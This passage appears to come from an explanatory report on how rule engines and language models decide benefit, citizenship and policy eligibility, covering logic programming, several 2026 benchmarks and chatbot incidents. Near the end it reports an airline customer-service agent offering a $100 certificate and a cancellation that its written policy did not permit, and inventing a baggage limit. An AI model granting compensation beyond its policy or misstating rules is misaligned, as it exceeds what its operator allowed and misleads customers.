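In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules without legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, which has about 500 rules in the style of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has the form "A if B and C".

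Section 11 of the Act has the same structure as the invented heating grant. It made people British citizens on the day the Act took effect if they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the UK. It excluded some people who had registered under a 1964 law, unless they met a further requirement. In simplified form, the program contains two rules:

1. A person becomes a British citizen if they were a citizen of the UK and Colonies, had the right to live in the UK, and the 1964 exclusion does not apply to them.
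2. The 1964 exclusion applies to a person if they registered under the 1964 law and do not meet the further requirement.

The program handles each "not" by negation as failure. It tries every way of proving the statement that follows "not", and if they all fail, it treats the statement as false. Suppose a woman meets both conditions, registered under the 1964 law, and meets the further requirement. The program tries to prove that the exclusion applies to her. Rule 2 applies only if the program can't prove that she meets the requirement, but it can, so rule 2 fails. The program has no other way to prove the exclusion, so it treats the exclusion as false and concludes that she is a citizen.

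Negation as failure is a form of closed-world reading. Sergot and colleagues consider it natural for exclusions, since it is reasonable to assume that an exclusion doesn't apply to someone if nobody can show that it does. But as with Reiter's airline database, this assumption is safe only when the program has all the relevant facts. A heating-grant program that didn't know how Ben pays for heating couldn't prove that he is excluded, so it would wrongly grant him the money. If it knew that Carla's rent includes heating but didn't know that she pays the winter supplement, it would wrongly refuse her. Missing clauses in a leaflet can cause the same two errors.

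The nationality program reduced this risk by asking the user for facts. In a sample session about a boy called Peter, it asked when and where he was born, who his father was and whether his father had been a citizen, and only then confirmed that Peter was British. The user could type "why" to see which rule had prompted a question.

The rule on abandoned babies caused more trouble. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies. Under negation as failure, it would conclude that neither does, treat that as showing the contrary, and deny the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, but they were not entirely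 satisfied with this solution.

Kowalski (1989) explains in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* that negation as failure turns every "if" into "only if", whether or not the law's drafters meant that. They did mean it in section 37 of the Act, which ends with a clause that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski proposed that programmers should declare which lists of cases are complete, and that programs should use negation as failure only for those lists. A heating-grant program built this way would refuse Dora, whose income is too high, only if the town had declared that there was no other route to the grant.

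### Four readings of "not"

Logicians have developed other ways to read "not", which give different answers when rules refer to each other in a circle. Suppose a town offers two grants, and each is open only to people who don't get the other. Eva meets all the other conditions for both. The rules are consistent with two outcomes: she gets only the first grant, or she gets only the second. Whether she "can get" the first grant depends on which reading of "not" is used.

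Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a test called NAF-Bench to find out whether language models can follow whichever reading the prompt specifies. One of their sample programs has four rules:

- a is true if b is true;
- b is true if c is not true;
- c is true if d is not true;
- d is true if b is not true.

The question is whether a is true. If b is true, then d is not true, so c is true, which means b is not true. If b is not true, then d is true, so c is not true, which means b is true. Both assumptions contradict themselves, so the program has no consistent outcome. The table compares the four readings for Eva and for this program.

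| Reading | When the answer is yes | Eva's first grant | Is a true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It holds in at least one consistent outcome | Yes | No |
| Sceptical | It holds in every consistent outcome | No | Yes |
| Well-founded | It follows without relying on an unresolved circle | Undefined | Undefined |
| Prolog-style | A step-by-step search proves it | The search never ends | The search never ends |

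The sceptical "yes" for the sample program is a technicality: with no consistent outcomes, there is none in which a fails.

The main test uses 120 longer programs in four groups of 30. One group has no circles, so the answer is yes under every reading. Another resembles Eva's case, and a third resembles the sample program. In the last group, the rules form a circle but every consistent outcome leads to yes. Bao's team wrote the rules out as English sentences and found the correct answers with logic solvers, software that applies such rules exactly. Each model received 600 prompts, seeing every program once with each reading specified and once with none.

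When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all 120 programs. They answered yes if there was at least one consistent outcome and all such outcomes agreed. Otherwise, they said the answer could not be determined. This policy is sensible but doesn't exactly match any of the four readings, although it agrees with the well-founded reading on 90 programs.

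The smaller open-weight models had no consistent default. Llama 3 8B answered yes for 89 of the 120 programs, including 48 of the 60 that the two stronger models labeled undetermined. Qwen2.5-coder and DeepSeek-R1 were often too cautious on the 30 programs without circles, where the correct answer was always yes. They answered that it could not be determined in 20 and 22 of those cases, respectively.

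The next table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt did name a reading.

| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Prolog-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

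The perfect scores are for programs of one size. When Bao and colleagues reordered the same rules, which does not change the logic, Sonnet 5 still scored 99.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 100. The three open models gave inconsistent answers in 54 to 67 per cent of cases, but they are fairly old. On a separate public test set, the newer open model Gemma 4 31B scored between 78 and 100 per cent on each reading.

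The models erred in both directions. OpenAI's o4-mini usually recognised that a circle left a statement undefined, but then sometimes treated "undefined" as "false" and concluded "definitely no". To an applicant, this would be a refusal in a case that the rules leave open. Llama 3 tended to follow the chain of "if" statements through the circle and answer yes. On the programs like the sample, this gave it 25 of 30 correct under the sceptical reading, where yes is right on a technicality, but only 2 of 30 under the credulous reading. Part of DeepSeek-R1's low score comes from how it reported its answers. When the correct answer was "undefined", its reasoning reached that conclusion about 80 per cent of the time, but it chose the matching option only 26 per cent of the time.

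Rules like the heating grant contain no circles, so all four readings agree about Ana, Ben and Carla once the facts are complete. On the programs without circles, the open models scored 65 to 81 per cent when the prompt named a reading. NAF-Bench is harder than most eligibility questions because some of its programs contain circles, but its artificially tidy sentences make it easier in another respect.

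### Letting a solver apply the rules

Bao and colleagues also tried to correct the open models' mistakes, using 44 programs under the well-founded reading. In one test, the model only translated the English rules into a logic program, and a solver worked out the answer. Excluding replies with no usable answer, accuracy rose from 59 to 95 per cent for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62 to 89 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49 to 74 for Llama 3. The models could evidently translate correctly many of the rules that they had failed to apply. Most of the remaining errors came from faulty translations.

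Asking the models to state whether each proposition was true before answering also helped, but less. The scores were 82 per cent for Qwen2.5-coder, 69 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 per cent for Llama 3. Llama 3's gain disappears if replies without a usable answer count as wrong.

Fine-tuning worked well on familiar wording. After training on solver-checked solutions, a small Gemma 3 model went from 18 to 40 correct answers out of 44 on new programs presented as stories. When the same programs used abstract propositions, it got 28 right, compared with 30 before training. The model had apparently learned to handle a type of story rather than the general method. A developer who fine-tunes a model on housing rules therefore cannot assume that it will apply exceptions correctly in tax rules.

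### Required, unless, unless

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules that look more like real eligibility rules. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the rule engine they compare with the models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the models fail. They have published their test cases and results, which lets others check them.

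The study covers 225 scenarios. Fifty-six concern the UK citizenship requirement about knowledge of life in Britain, and 43 the one about knowledge of English. Both requirements mostly offer alternative ways to qualify, such as passing a test or having an exemption. Another 68 scenarios fall under an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 under invented building-insurance terms. The rules in these two sets have the nested form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". For each scenario, the model received the full rules and a list of facts about the applicant or claim.

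The spacecraft law has this chain:

1. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through clause 4. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person every time. Opus also rejected a licensed 60-year-old with 999 hours applying for an orbital mission. Clause 3 removes that person's age exemption, but they don't need it because they meet clause 1. Opus seems to have stopped at the lost exemption without returning to the basic requirement.

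In March, Opus got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, Sonnet got 62 and GPT-5.4 got all 68. All three models got every English-language scenario right, so alternative routes alone were not the problem. All the errors in the March tests were false denials. Simpson and colleagues ran Opus ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped.

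They then rewrote the prompt to target the fault, telling Opus to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. False denials fell from seven to four, but 20 false grants appeared, and correct answers dropped from 61 to 44. Opus now accepted applicants with 499 flight hours and applicants with expired medical certificates. It also accepted older applicants for orbital missions, even though clause 3 had removed their age exemption. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 made only one error, a false denial. The experiment tested only one rewritten prompt, so a better one might have fixed Opus's false denials without adding false grants. But it shows that telling a model to look for exemptions can shift its errors from false denials toward false grants, even when the rules stay the same.

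Most of the failures disappeared within weeks. In April 2026, with the original prompt, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, answered all of them correctly, along with 16 new ones. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft set. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced updates, since the model names and the testing software had stayed the same. That is plausible, but their software has caused errors before. An early version of the study scored GPT-5.3 at 27 per cent on 11 insurance scenarios, which they corrected to 64 per cent after finding that the software had cut off some of the model's replies.

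They also wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios in April. In one of them, a builder on a £200 million project claims for damage done in order to reach a defective part. One clause restores cover for such damage on projects worth £100 million or more, but an earlier clause has already blocked this claim because the damage was not a consequence of the defective part failing. Three of the four model set-ups (GPT-5.4 on its default setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) applied the later clause and wrongly said that the policy covered the damage. The fourth was GPT-5.4 on a setting that made it reason before answering, which it did not do by default, and it got all 20 scenarios right.

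Models can make opposite errors on the same kind of rule. In March, they overlooked a clause that helped the applicant, while on this claim they relied on a helpful clause that did not apply. A person with no legal training wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist has checked them, but the expected answers follow from the study's own wording.

### What a rule engine can and can't fix

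The Aethis engine works much like the nationality program. A language model drafts the rules as code, people test them on known cases, and a solver applies them to each applicant. For the spacecraft chain, the solver checks whether the applicant meets clause 1, or has the age exemption on a mission that isn't orbital, or has 1,000 hours. Any one of the three is enough, so the solver can't give an exemption too little weight.

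The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but the study used the same formal rules to define the right answers, so this is not an independent test. A fairer comparison uses LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks written by other researchers. On 949 cases from nine tasks, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules, and together they got 900 right. Working alone, Opus 4.7 got 879, Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got 595.

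GPT-5.4's score is misleadingly low. With the standard prompts, which include worked examples, it answered yes to almost every question in one contract task. Removing the examples raised its score on that task from 83 to 143 out of 154. On the six tasks that Simpson and colleagues picked at random, the engine's small lead over the Claude models could also have been due to chance. The engine did best on tasks they had chosen for their multi-part rules. On the rule against hearsay evidence, for example, it got 45 of 47 cases right, compared with 35 to 40 for the models alone.

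Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the engine is only guaranteed to apply the encoded rules correctly. A heating-grant engine built from the town's first leaflet would have no exclusion to apply, so it would grant Ben the money every time. Expert test cases could reveal the omission, but only if the experts thought to include a tenant like Ben. The engine would also need information about how Ben pays for heating, and it would have no rule that made it request this.

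### Missing text or faulty reasoning

The models in these two studies made both false grants and false denials even with the full rules in the prompt, so faulty reasoning can cause either error when no text is missing. The March errors were all false denials, which makes them especially hard to explain with the omission hypothesis, since it predicts too many grants.

Asking each question with and without the full rules helps separate the causes of errors. If a model answers from memory that Ben qualifies, but correctly answers that he doesn't when the rules are in the prompt, it can apply the exclusion and probably hadn't learned it or couldn't retrieve it. If both answers are wrong, the model has a problem with reading or reasoning, whatever its training text contained.

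This comparison works best with models that rarely fail when they have the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to that on NAF-Bench, so if they make mistakes on benefit questions answered from memory, the cause is more likely to be missing, outdated or unrecalled text. This inference is weaker for long documents. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested 11 models on scenarios with many connected rules and found that they sometimes left out a rule they needed, misused the conditions of an exception or failed to carry a conclusion from one rule to the next. When a model overlooks an exclusion in a long document, its answer looks the same as if the exclusion had not been there. Service agents that work from a company's policy face this problem too, and they also have to gather the facts from a conversation instead of a list.

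Training text could also affect how a model reasons about rules given in its prompt. A model that has mostly read descriptions without exceptions might give too little weight to an exception in the prompt. That would fit the March false denials, but neither study examined the models' training text, so this remains a guess. Testing it would require training two copies of a model on text that differs only in how often it states exceptions, then having both apply the same unfamiliar rule from the prompt.

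## What models recall about US food and medical benefits

People who ask a chatbot about a benefit rarely paste in the regulation, so the model has to recall the rules from training or look them up. Several research groups have tested this on US benefits, but most of their scores don't show whether the wrong answers overstated or understated eligibility.

### One question about savings

Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes a one-question test: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" In August and September 2025, Propel, a company that applies AI to public benefits, asked this of 44 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released over about 18 months. Propel chose the question because people who have just lost a job often have some savings, and may not apply if they think their savings disqualify them.

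Under the ordinary federal rules for fiscal year 2027, a household can't get SNAP if it has more than $3,000 in savings and similar assets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The limit is higher for households that include an elderly or disabled person. But most states waive the limit through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. Under this option, a household can automatically qualify for SNAP if it qualifies for a non-cash benefit funded by Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the federal welfare grant to states. That benefit can be very small: a brochure is enough in Alabama, and Oklahoma uses a phone number for information and referrals, according to USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), a chart of the states' choices.

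The models from early 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, often suggested that the person would not qualify. GPT-3.5 answered that the savings "may make you ineligible for SNAP, as there are asset limits". This is literally true because of the "may", but Propel argues that an ordinary reader would think applying was probably pointless, which is wrong in most states. By mid-2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned that some states had dropped the limit, but their answers were vague and sometimes gave outdated amounts. The best models of 2025, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4, named 13 states that kept a limit and explained that the other 37 and Washington, DC, had none for most applicants. Some added that Nebraska's limit is $25,000, so $10,000 would not disqualify the person there either.

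The early answers in effect wrongly told people they were ineligible. Propel attributes this to websites that repeat the federal limit without mentioning that most states waive it, so a model that reproduces them leaves out the exception too. The second heating-grant leaflet wrongly excluded Carla because it also omitted an exception.

Propel did not examine the models' training text, though. The later models evidently learned the state rules, so the earlier ones may have been trained on text about the exception and failed to recall it. The newer models probably differed in size, the recency of their training text and the amount of reasoning they did before answering, and the test can't show which of these mattered. Reasoning alone would hardly have been enough, because a model can't deduce from facts about hunger or savings that a brochure cancels a savings limit.

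A single question is also weak evidence of general accuracy. The right answer is "probably yes, depending on your state", so a model could do better on it just by becoming more likely to say yes. The test is good at catching false denials but poor at catching false claims of eligibility. Propel also used Claude Opus 4.1, itself among the best performers, to run the research, compare the answers and check the facts.

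### The state rules in late 2026

The table shows the savings limits for most households, based on USDA's June 2026 chart. Seven states are missing from the chart because they have not adopted the option, so they apply the federal limit.

| Savings limit | States | Is $10,000 too much? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 states and Washington, DC | No |
| $25,000 | Nebraska | No |
| $5,000 to $5,500 | Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Texas | Yes |
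| $3,000, or more with an elderly or disabled member | Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Wyoming | Yes |

Twelve states therefore keep a savings limit. The best models named thirteen, wrongly including Alaska. Alaska Division of Public Assistance's *SNAP Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025) announced that the broader rule would cover most households that applied or renewed from 1 July 2025, and the August edition of USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025) already showed Alaska with no savings limit. When Propel ran its test, the answers it praised would have wrongly discouraged an Alaskan with $10,000 in savings. The test counted those answers as correct because Propel's list contained the same mistake.

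The better answers also risked some false grants. GPT-5 wrote that in the states without a limit "your $10,000 is irrelevant - only your income matters." This ignores SNAP's other exclusions, such as those for many students and for strikers. Savings can also still matter in these states. Alaska's notice lists households that the broader rule does not cover, including those whose head doesn't comply with work requirements and those with a member disqualified for deliberately breaking programme rules. These households have to meet the ordinary federal requirements, so $10,000 would normally rule them out. The 2024 models tended to miss the exception to the savings limit, while GPT-5's answer missed the exclusions from that exception.

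A correct answer about savings may soon become wrong. On 10 November 2026, USDA proposed restricting this route to households that receive cash or similar continuing support. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Rule Would Take SNAP Away From Millions More Working Families* points out that states would lose their flexibility over both income limits and asset tests. Cruce (2026), in *USDA's Own Math*, reports the department's estimate that 6.3 million people would stop receiving SNAP in fiscal year 2029. The public can comment on the proposal until 10 December.

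If the government adopts the proposal, a model that has memorised "most states ignore your savings" will start telling some people with savings that they qualify when they don't. Even before then, a model that has read many articles about the proposal might treat it as law and tell people with savings that they no longer qualify, much as media reports wrongly suggested after 2014 that students had lost SNAP.

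### Medicaid limits from the wrong year or state

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested what models recall about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Its 153 questions asked for three income limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC: one for pregnant women, one for infants under one, and one for parents and other caretakers. Each question defined the limit exactly and asked for its value in July 2025 as a percentage of the federal poverty level. The correct answers came from the data book of the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission.

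Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question twice, without web search and with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy was 59 per cent on the limits for pregnancy, 48 per cent on those for infants and only 21 per cent on those for parents. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 57, 68 and 28 per cent.

The scores for parents slightly understate the models' accuracy. Some tables add five percentage points to the limit, because states disregard that much income in certain cases. Claude gave the higher limit both times for nine jurisdictions, and GPT did so for six. If those answers count as right, each model was still right both times for only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions.

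The next table covers all three limits and sorts the wrong figures that a model gave identically both times.

| What the wrong figure matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The same state's limit in an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| A common federal threshold, such as 138 per cent | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

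GPT gave New Mexico's limit for infants as 405 per cent, which is New York's limit. Such matches can easily be coincidences, because the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each kind of limit. Feng therefore compared each wrong answer with the state's own records before looking at other states. Claude's figure of 41 per cent for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but it also matches Oklahoma's limit from 2018, so Feng classed it as outdated. Claude's figure of 218 per cent for Indiana matches Kentucky's limit but nothing in Indiana's records from 2018 to 2025, so Feng classed it as another state's figure.

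This choice has a large effect on the totals. Counting every match with another state would raise them from 10 to 37 for Claude and from 25 to 47 for GPT, while Feng's strictest check lowers them to 8 and 15. The matches also don't prove that a model retrieved a fact about the wrong state. Feng tested whether limits a model gave correctly for one state affected its answers for others and found no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out.

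Feng did not report whether the wrong limits were too high or too low, so the study doesn't show whether they would cause more false grants or false denials. If a state's true limit is 150 per cent of the poverty line and a model gives 200, it will wrongly accept someone at 180 per cent, and if the figures are reversed, it will wrongly refuse that person. Outdated limits for parents might cause more false grants, because some states set these limits in dollars. A limit of $500 a month is 25 per cent of a $2,000 poverty line but only 20 per cent of a $2,500 one. If the dollar amount stays fixed as the poverty line rises, a model that uses the old percentage will accept some parents who now earn too much. If a state raises its dollar amount faster than the poverty line rises, the model will instead refuse some parents who qualify.

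A model that recalls the wrong limit can still give the right answer about a particular person. Someone with almost no income may fall below both the true limit and the recalled one, and a parent who earns too much for the parents' group may qualify for Medicaid through another group.

These results fit the omission hypothesis poorly. The official data book states every limit, and many wrong answers were real limits from another year or possibly another state. A model can apparently learn that a limit exists and roughly what it looks like, but still give the wrong number for the place the user asked about.

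### Search and follow-up questions

*Public Benefits Bench*, from the model evaluation company Vals AI, covers a much wider range of SNAP problems than Propel's single question, including applying for benefits and losing a benefit card. It has 459 questions and 2,931 criteria for a good answer, which SNAP policy experts validated. Vals AI publishes results for 230 of the questions, selected at random. A model's score is the share of criteria that its answers meet.

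In the original study, from June 2026, twelve models answered with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the client questions. GPT-5.5 played the client and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. In a check on 124 criteria, the grader agreed with the experts about 81 per cent of the time. The average scores were:

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
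| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

The score of 28.2 per cent reflects more than recall. A client might ask whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and mention the size of the bonus only if the model asks for it. A model that can't ask has to guess or cover every possibility, however well it knows the rules.

The conversations may also have helped in less realistic ways. In an example that Vals AI published, the simulated client's instructions included a rule that a good answer should mention, so its follow-up questions could have steered the model towards that rule. A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to meet the criteria. Search helped less than conversation and sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for single answers fell from 34.7 to 32.1 per cent when it could search.

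The published example is about how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri after someone stops qualifying. Federal rules let states remove the money either nine months after issuing it or after the card has gone unused for nine months. The model reported that it couldn't find which method Missouri uses, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. This open-world reading still gives the client something useful to do, but the answer met only three of the five criteria.

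Newer models score higher. In the update of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90. Vals AI tests newly added models only with both search and conversation, so these scores don't show how much the models can recall without them. The grader is also a Claude model and may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, although Vals AI chose it because its judgements matched the experts' slightly more often than those of three rivals did.

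A model can lose marks on the benchmark for wrongly telling someone that they qualify or that they don't, and the benchmark does not separate these two errors. A model can also lose marks for leaving out useful advice, even when the advice has nothing to do with eligibility. In the Missouri example, the instructions call for a warning that large balances attract thieves.

One Vals AI result bears on the omission hypothesis. The 2025 law that changed SNAP tightened both the work requirements and the rules for non-citizens. Models scored lower on average on questions about recent changes, but did comparatively well on those about exceptions to the work requirements. Vals AI suspects that this is because people have discussed the work requirements so widely, while they seem to have said little about the changes for immigrants. If so, models learn a new restriction better when more people write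 about it, and they are most likely to miss an exclusion that nobody discusses.

The evidence for this is thin. The average score was 59.6 per cent on 33 questions about work requirements and 51.7 per cent on six about citizenship. If the questions counted equally, raising the score on one of those six from average to perfect would close the gap. Vals AI places the exceptions to the work requirements in the upper half of its ranking, but work requirements as a whole come 14th of the 23 topics it lists. It did not measure how much text about either change was in the models' training data, and the citizenship questions may have been harder. A lower score also wouldn't show whether the answers missed the new restrictions, treating some non-citizens as eligible when they aren't, or overstated them, excluding people who still qualify.

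### A program that asks the questions

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani et al., 2025) gave models the eligibility requirements, so they did not have to recall them. Its benchmark, BeNYfits, covers 82 benefits and services in New York, such as tax credits, child care and housing. A model has to find out which of several benefits a simulated household can get, using as few questions as possible. The requirements overlap (53 of the 82 depend on age, for instance), so a good interviewer asks for each fact once and reuses the answer. A household qualifies for a benefit if any of its members does.

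Toles and colleagues also built an agent called ProADA, which works in four steps:

1. Before the conversation, GPT-4o turns the requirements for each benefit into a short computer program.
2. The agent runs the program with an empty record of the household. The program stops as soon as it needs a fact that is not in the record, such as a child's age.
3. A language model asks the user for that fact and adds the answer to the record.
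4. The agent runs the program again and repeats the process until the program returns a yes or a no.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's grants that are correct) with recall (the share of eligible cases it finds). GPT-4o averaged 35.7 across two test sets when prompted to reason before each step. ProADA with GPT-4o averaged 55.6 and asked about as many questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. One researcher made 39 of the decisions by hand and got 89.7 per cent right.

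This is the only one of the four tests with both precision and recall published, so its results separate false grants from false denials. One test set has 56 households, chosen to cover as many reasons for qualifying or not qualifying as possible. The other has 25 households modelled on population statistics, and few of them are eligible for the benefits they ask about. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

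| Households | Method | Eligible cases refused | Grants that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Reasoning prompts | 54% | 44% |
| Varied | ProADA | 61% | 29% |
| Typical | Reasoning prompts | 75% | 82% |
| Typical | ProADA | 33% | 44% |

On the varied households, both methods had an F1 score of 50.4, but ProADA made less than half as many false grants as reasoning prompts did and slightly more false denials. Out of 305 decisions, the percentages correspond to 53 false grants and 79 false denials with reasoning prompts, and 23 false grants and 89 false denials with ProADA. On the typical households, ProADA made fewer errors of both kinds.

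Many of the false denials probably came from missing facts about the household. Toles and colleagues found that without ProADA's programs, the models' questions often covered only the user and so missed a relative who would have qualified. The programs usually listed every family member, but the model generating the questions could mix up which member a question was about. ProADA also could not continue sensibly if someone answered "I don't know".

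BeNYfits can't detect the false grants central to the omission hypothesis. Its requirements come from plain-English summaries, and Toles and colleagues acknowledge that some of these omit details found in fuller sources. They wrote the answer key from the same summaries, so if a summary omits an exclusion, a model that grants the benefit to an excluded person is marked correct. They also removed phrases such as "may be eligible" to reduce ambiguity, although such wording can indicate that further conditions apply.

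## Chatbots and service agents that promised too much

When a company or city runs a chatbot, the full rule usually exists somewhere, and a wrong promise can be discovered once someone acts on it.

### A bereavement fare in Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38.

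The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the bereavement policy does not apply to requests made after travel is complete. The chatbot had stated the opposite, so a missing sentence could explain only part of the error. Air Canada refused the refund, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

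Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the death and learned that each flight would cost about $380 at the bereavement rate. The employee may also have left out the rule on claiming the rate afterwards, since there is no evidence that the employee mentioned it.

It was not clear whether the published exclusion covered Moffatt's claim, because Moffatt first applied on 17 November, the day before the return flight, when the journey was not yet complete. The tribunal did not have to settle that question, because it treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a failure by a business to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the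 site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

Charles Richmond, the former Navy welder, lost his case over wrong advice because of limits on spending public money, which do not apply to an airline.

*Moffatt* is weak evidence about language models, however. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the faulty sentence in a script.

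### Advice to New York businesses

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. The chatbot used a language model and Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that covers technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses they could do things that are illegal.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants who use housing vouchers? | No | Landlords may not reject tenants because of their source of income, with a narrow exception for some small buildings |
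| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | State labour law forbids it |
| Do businesses have to accept cash? | No | City law has required most shops and restaurants to accept it since 2020 |

All three answers are false grants, although the ones about vouchers and cash are "no". A model that merely leaned towards "yes" would have got those two right.

The city had promoted the chatbot as a way to find information from its own business web pages. City agencies publish guidance on both the voucher rule and the cash rule, so both prohibitions were public. But the chatbot's collection may not have included that guidance, or the chatbot may have failed to find it when someone asked. A page about opening a restaurant could easily cover permits and inspections without repeating the ban on refusing cash. If the chatbot had only that page, it would have been in the same position as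 Ben with his leaflet.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, and the city strengthened its warnings to users. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut it down to save money.

### Airline agents with a written policy

Outsiders can't tell what text either of these chatbots used. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) removes that uncertainty by putting the whole policy in the agent's prompt. It tests language models as customer-service agents for an invented airline and an invented online shop. The agent also has software tools for reading and changing a database of bookings or orders. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

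A run passes if the database ends in the single state listed in the answer key and the agent has given the customer any required information. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

This scoring misses promises that never reach the database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for them in runs that had passed. In one, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket that cost $128. The airline's policy allows a cancellation if any of these is true:

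- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

None of them applied. The agent, which ran on Mistral-Large-3, looked up the booking and correctly explained why the customer could not have a full refund. It then offered to cancel the ticket anyway, without a refund, and to give the customer, a silver member, a $100 travel certificate as a goodwill gesture.

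The policy allows compensation only for customers who are silver or gold members, have insurance or fly business, and it offers a certificate for $100 per passenger when the airline cancels a flight. The airline had not cancelled this flight. The agent seems to have treated membership as sufficient, though it is only one of the requirements. The customer accepted the offer, but the conversation ended before the agent had cancelled anything. The run counted as a success because the database had not changed.

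Cao and colleagues also say the agent invented a restriction in this run when it told the customer that travel insurance is available only at the time of booking. They are mistaken, because the airline policy, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) reprint in full in *τ²-Bench*, says a customer "cannot add insurance after initial booking". Cao and colleagues themselves count the same refusal as correct when GPT-5 handles this customer. GPT-5 also refused the cancellation and a change of date, then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed.

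In another Mistral run, the agent did invent a restriction. It told a gold member travelling in economy that each passenger could check one free bag, when the policy allows three. It also made the opposite error with the same customer, offering business class on the outbound flights and economy on the return, although every flight in a booking must be in the same cabin.

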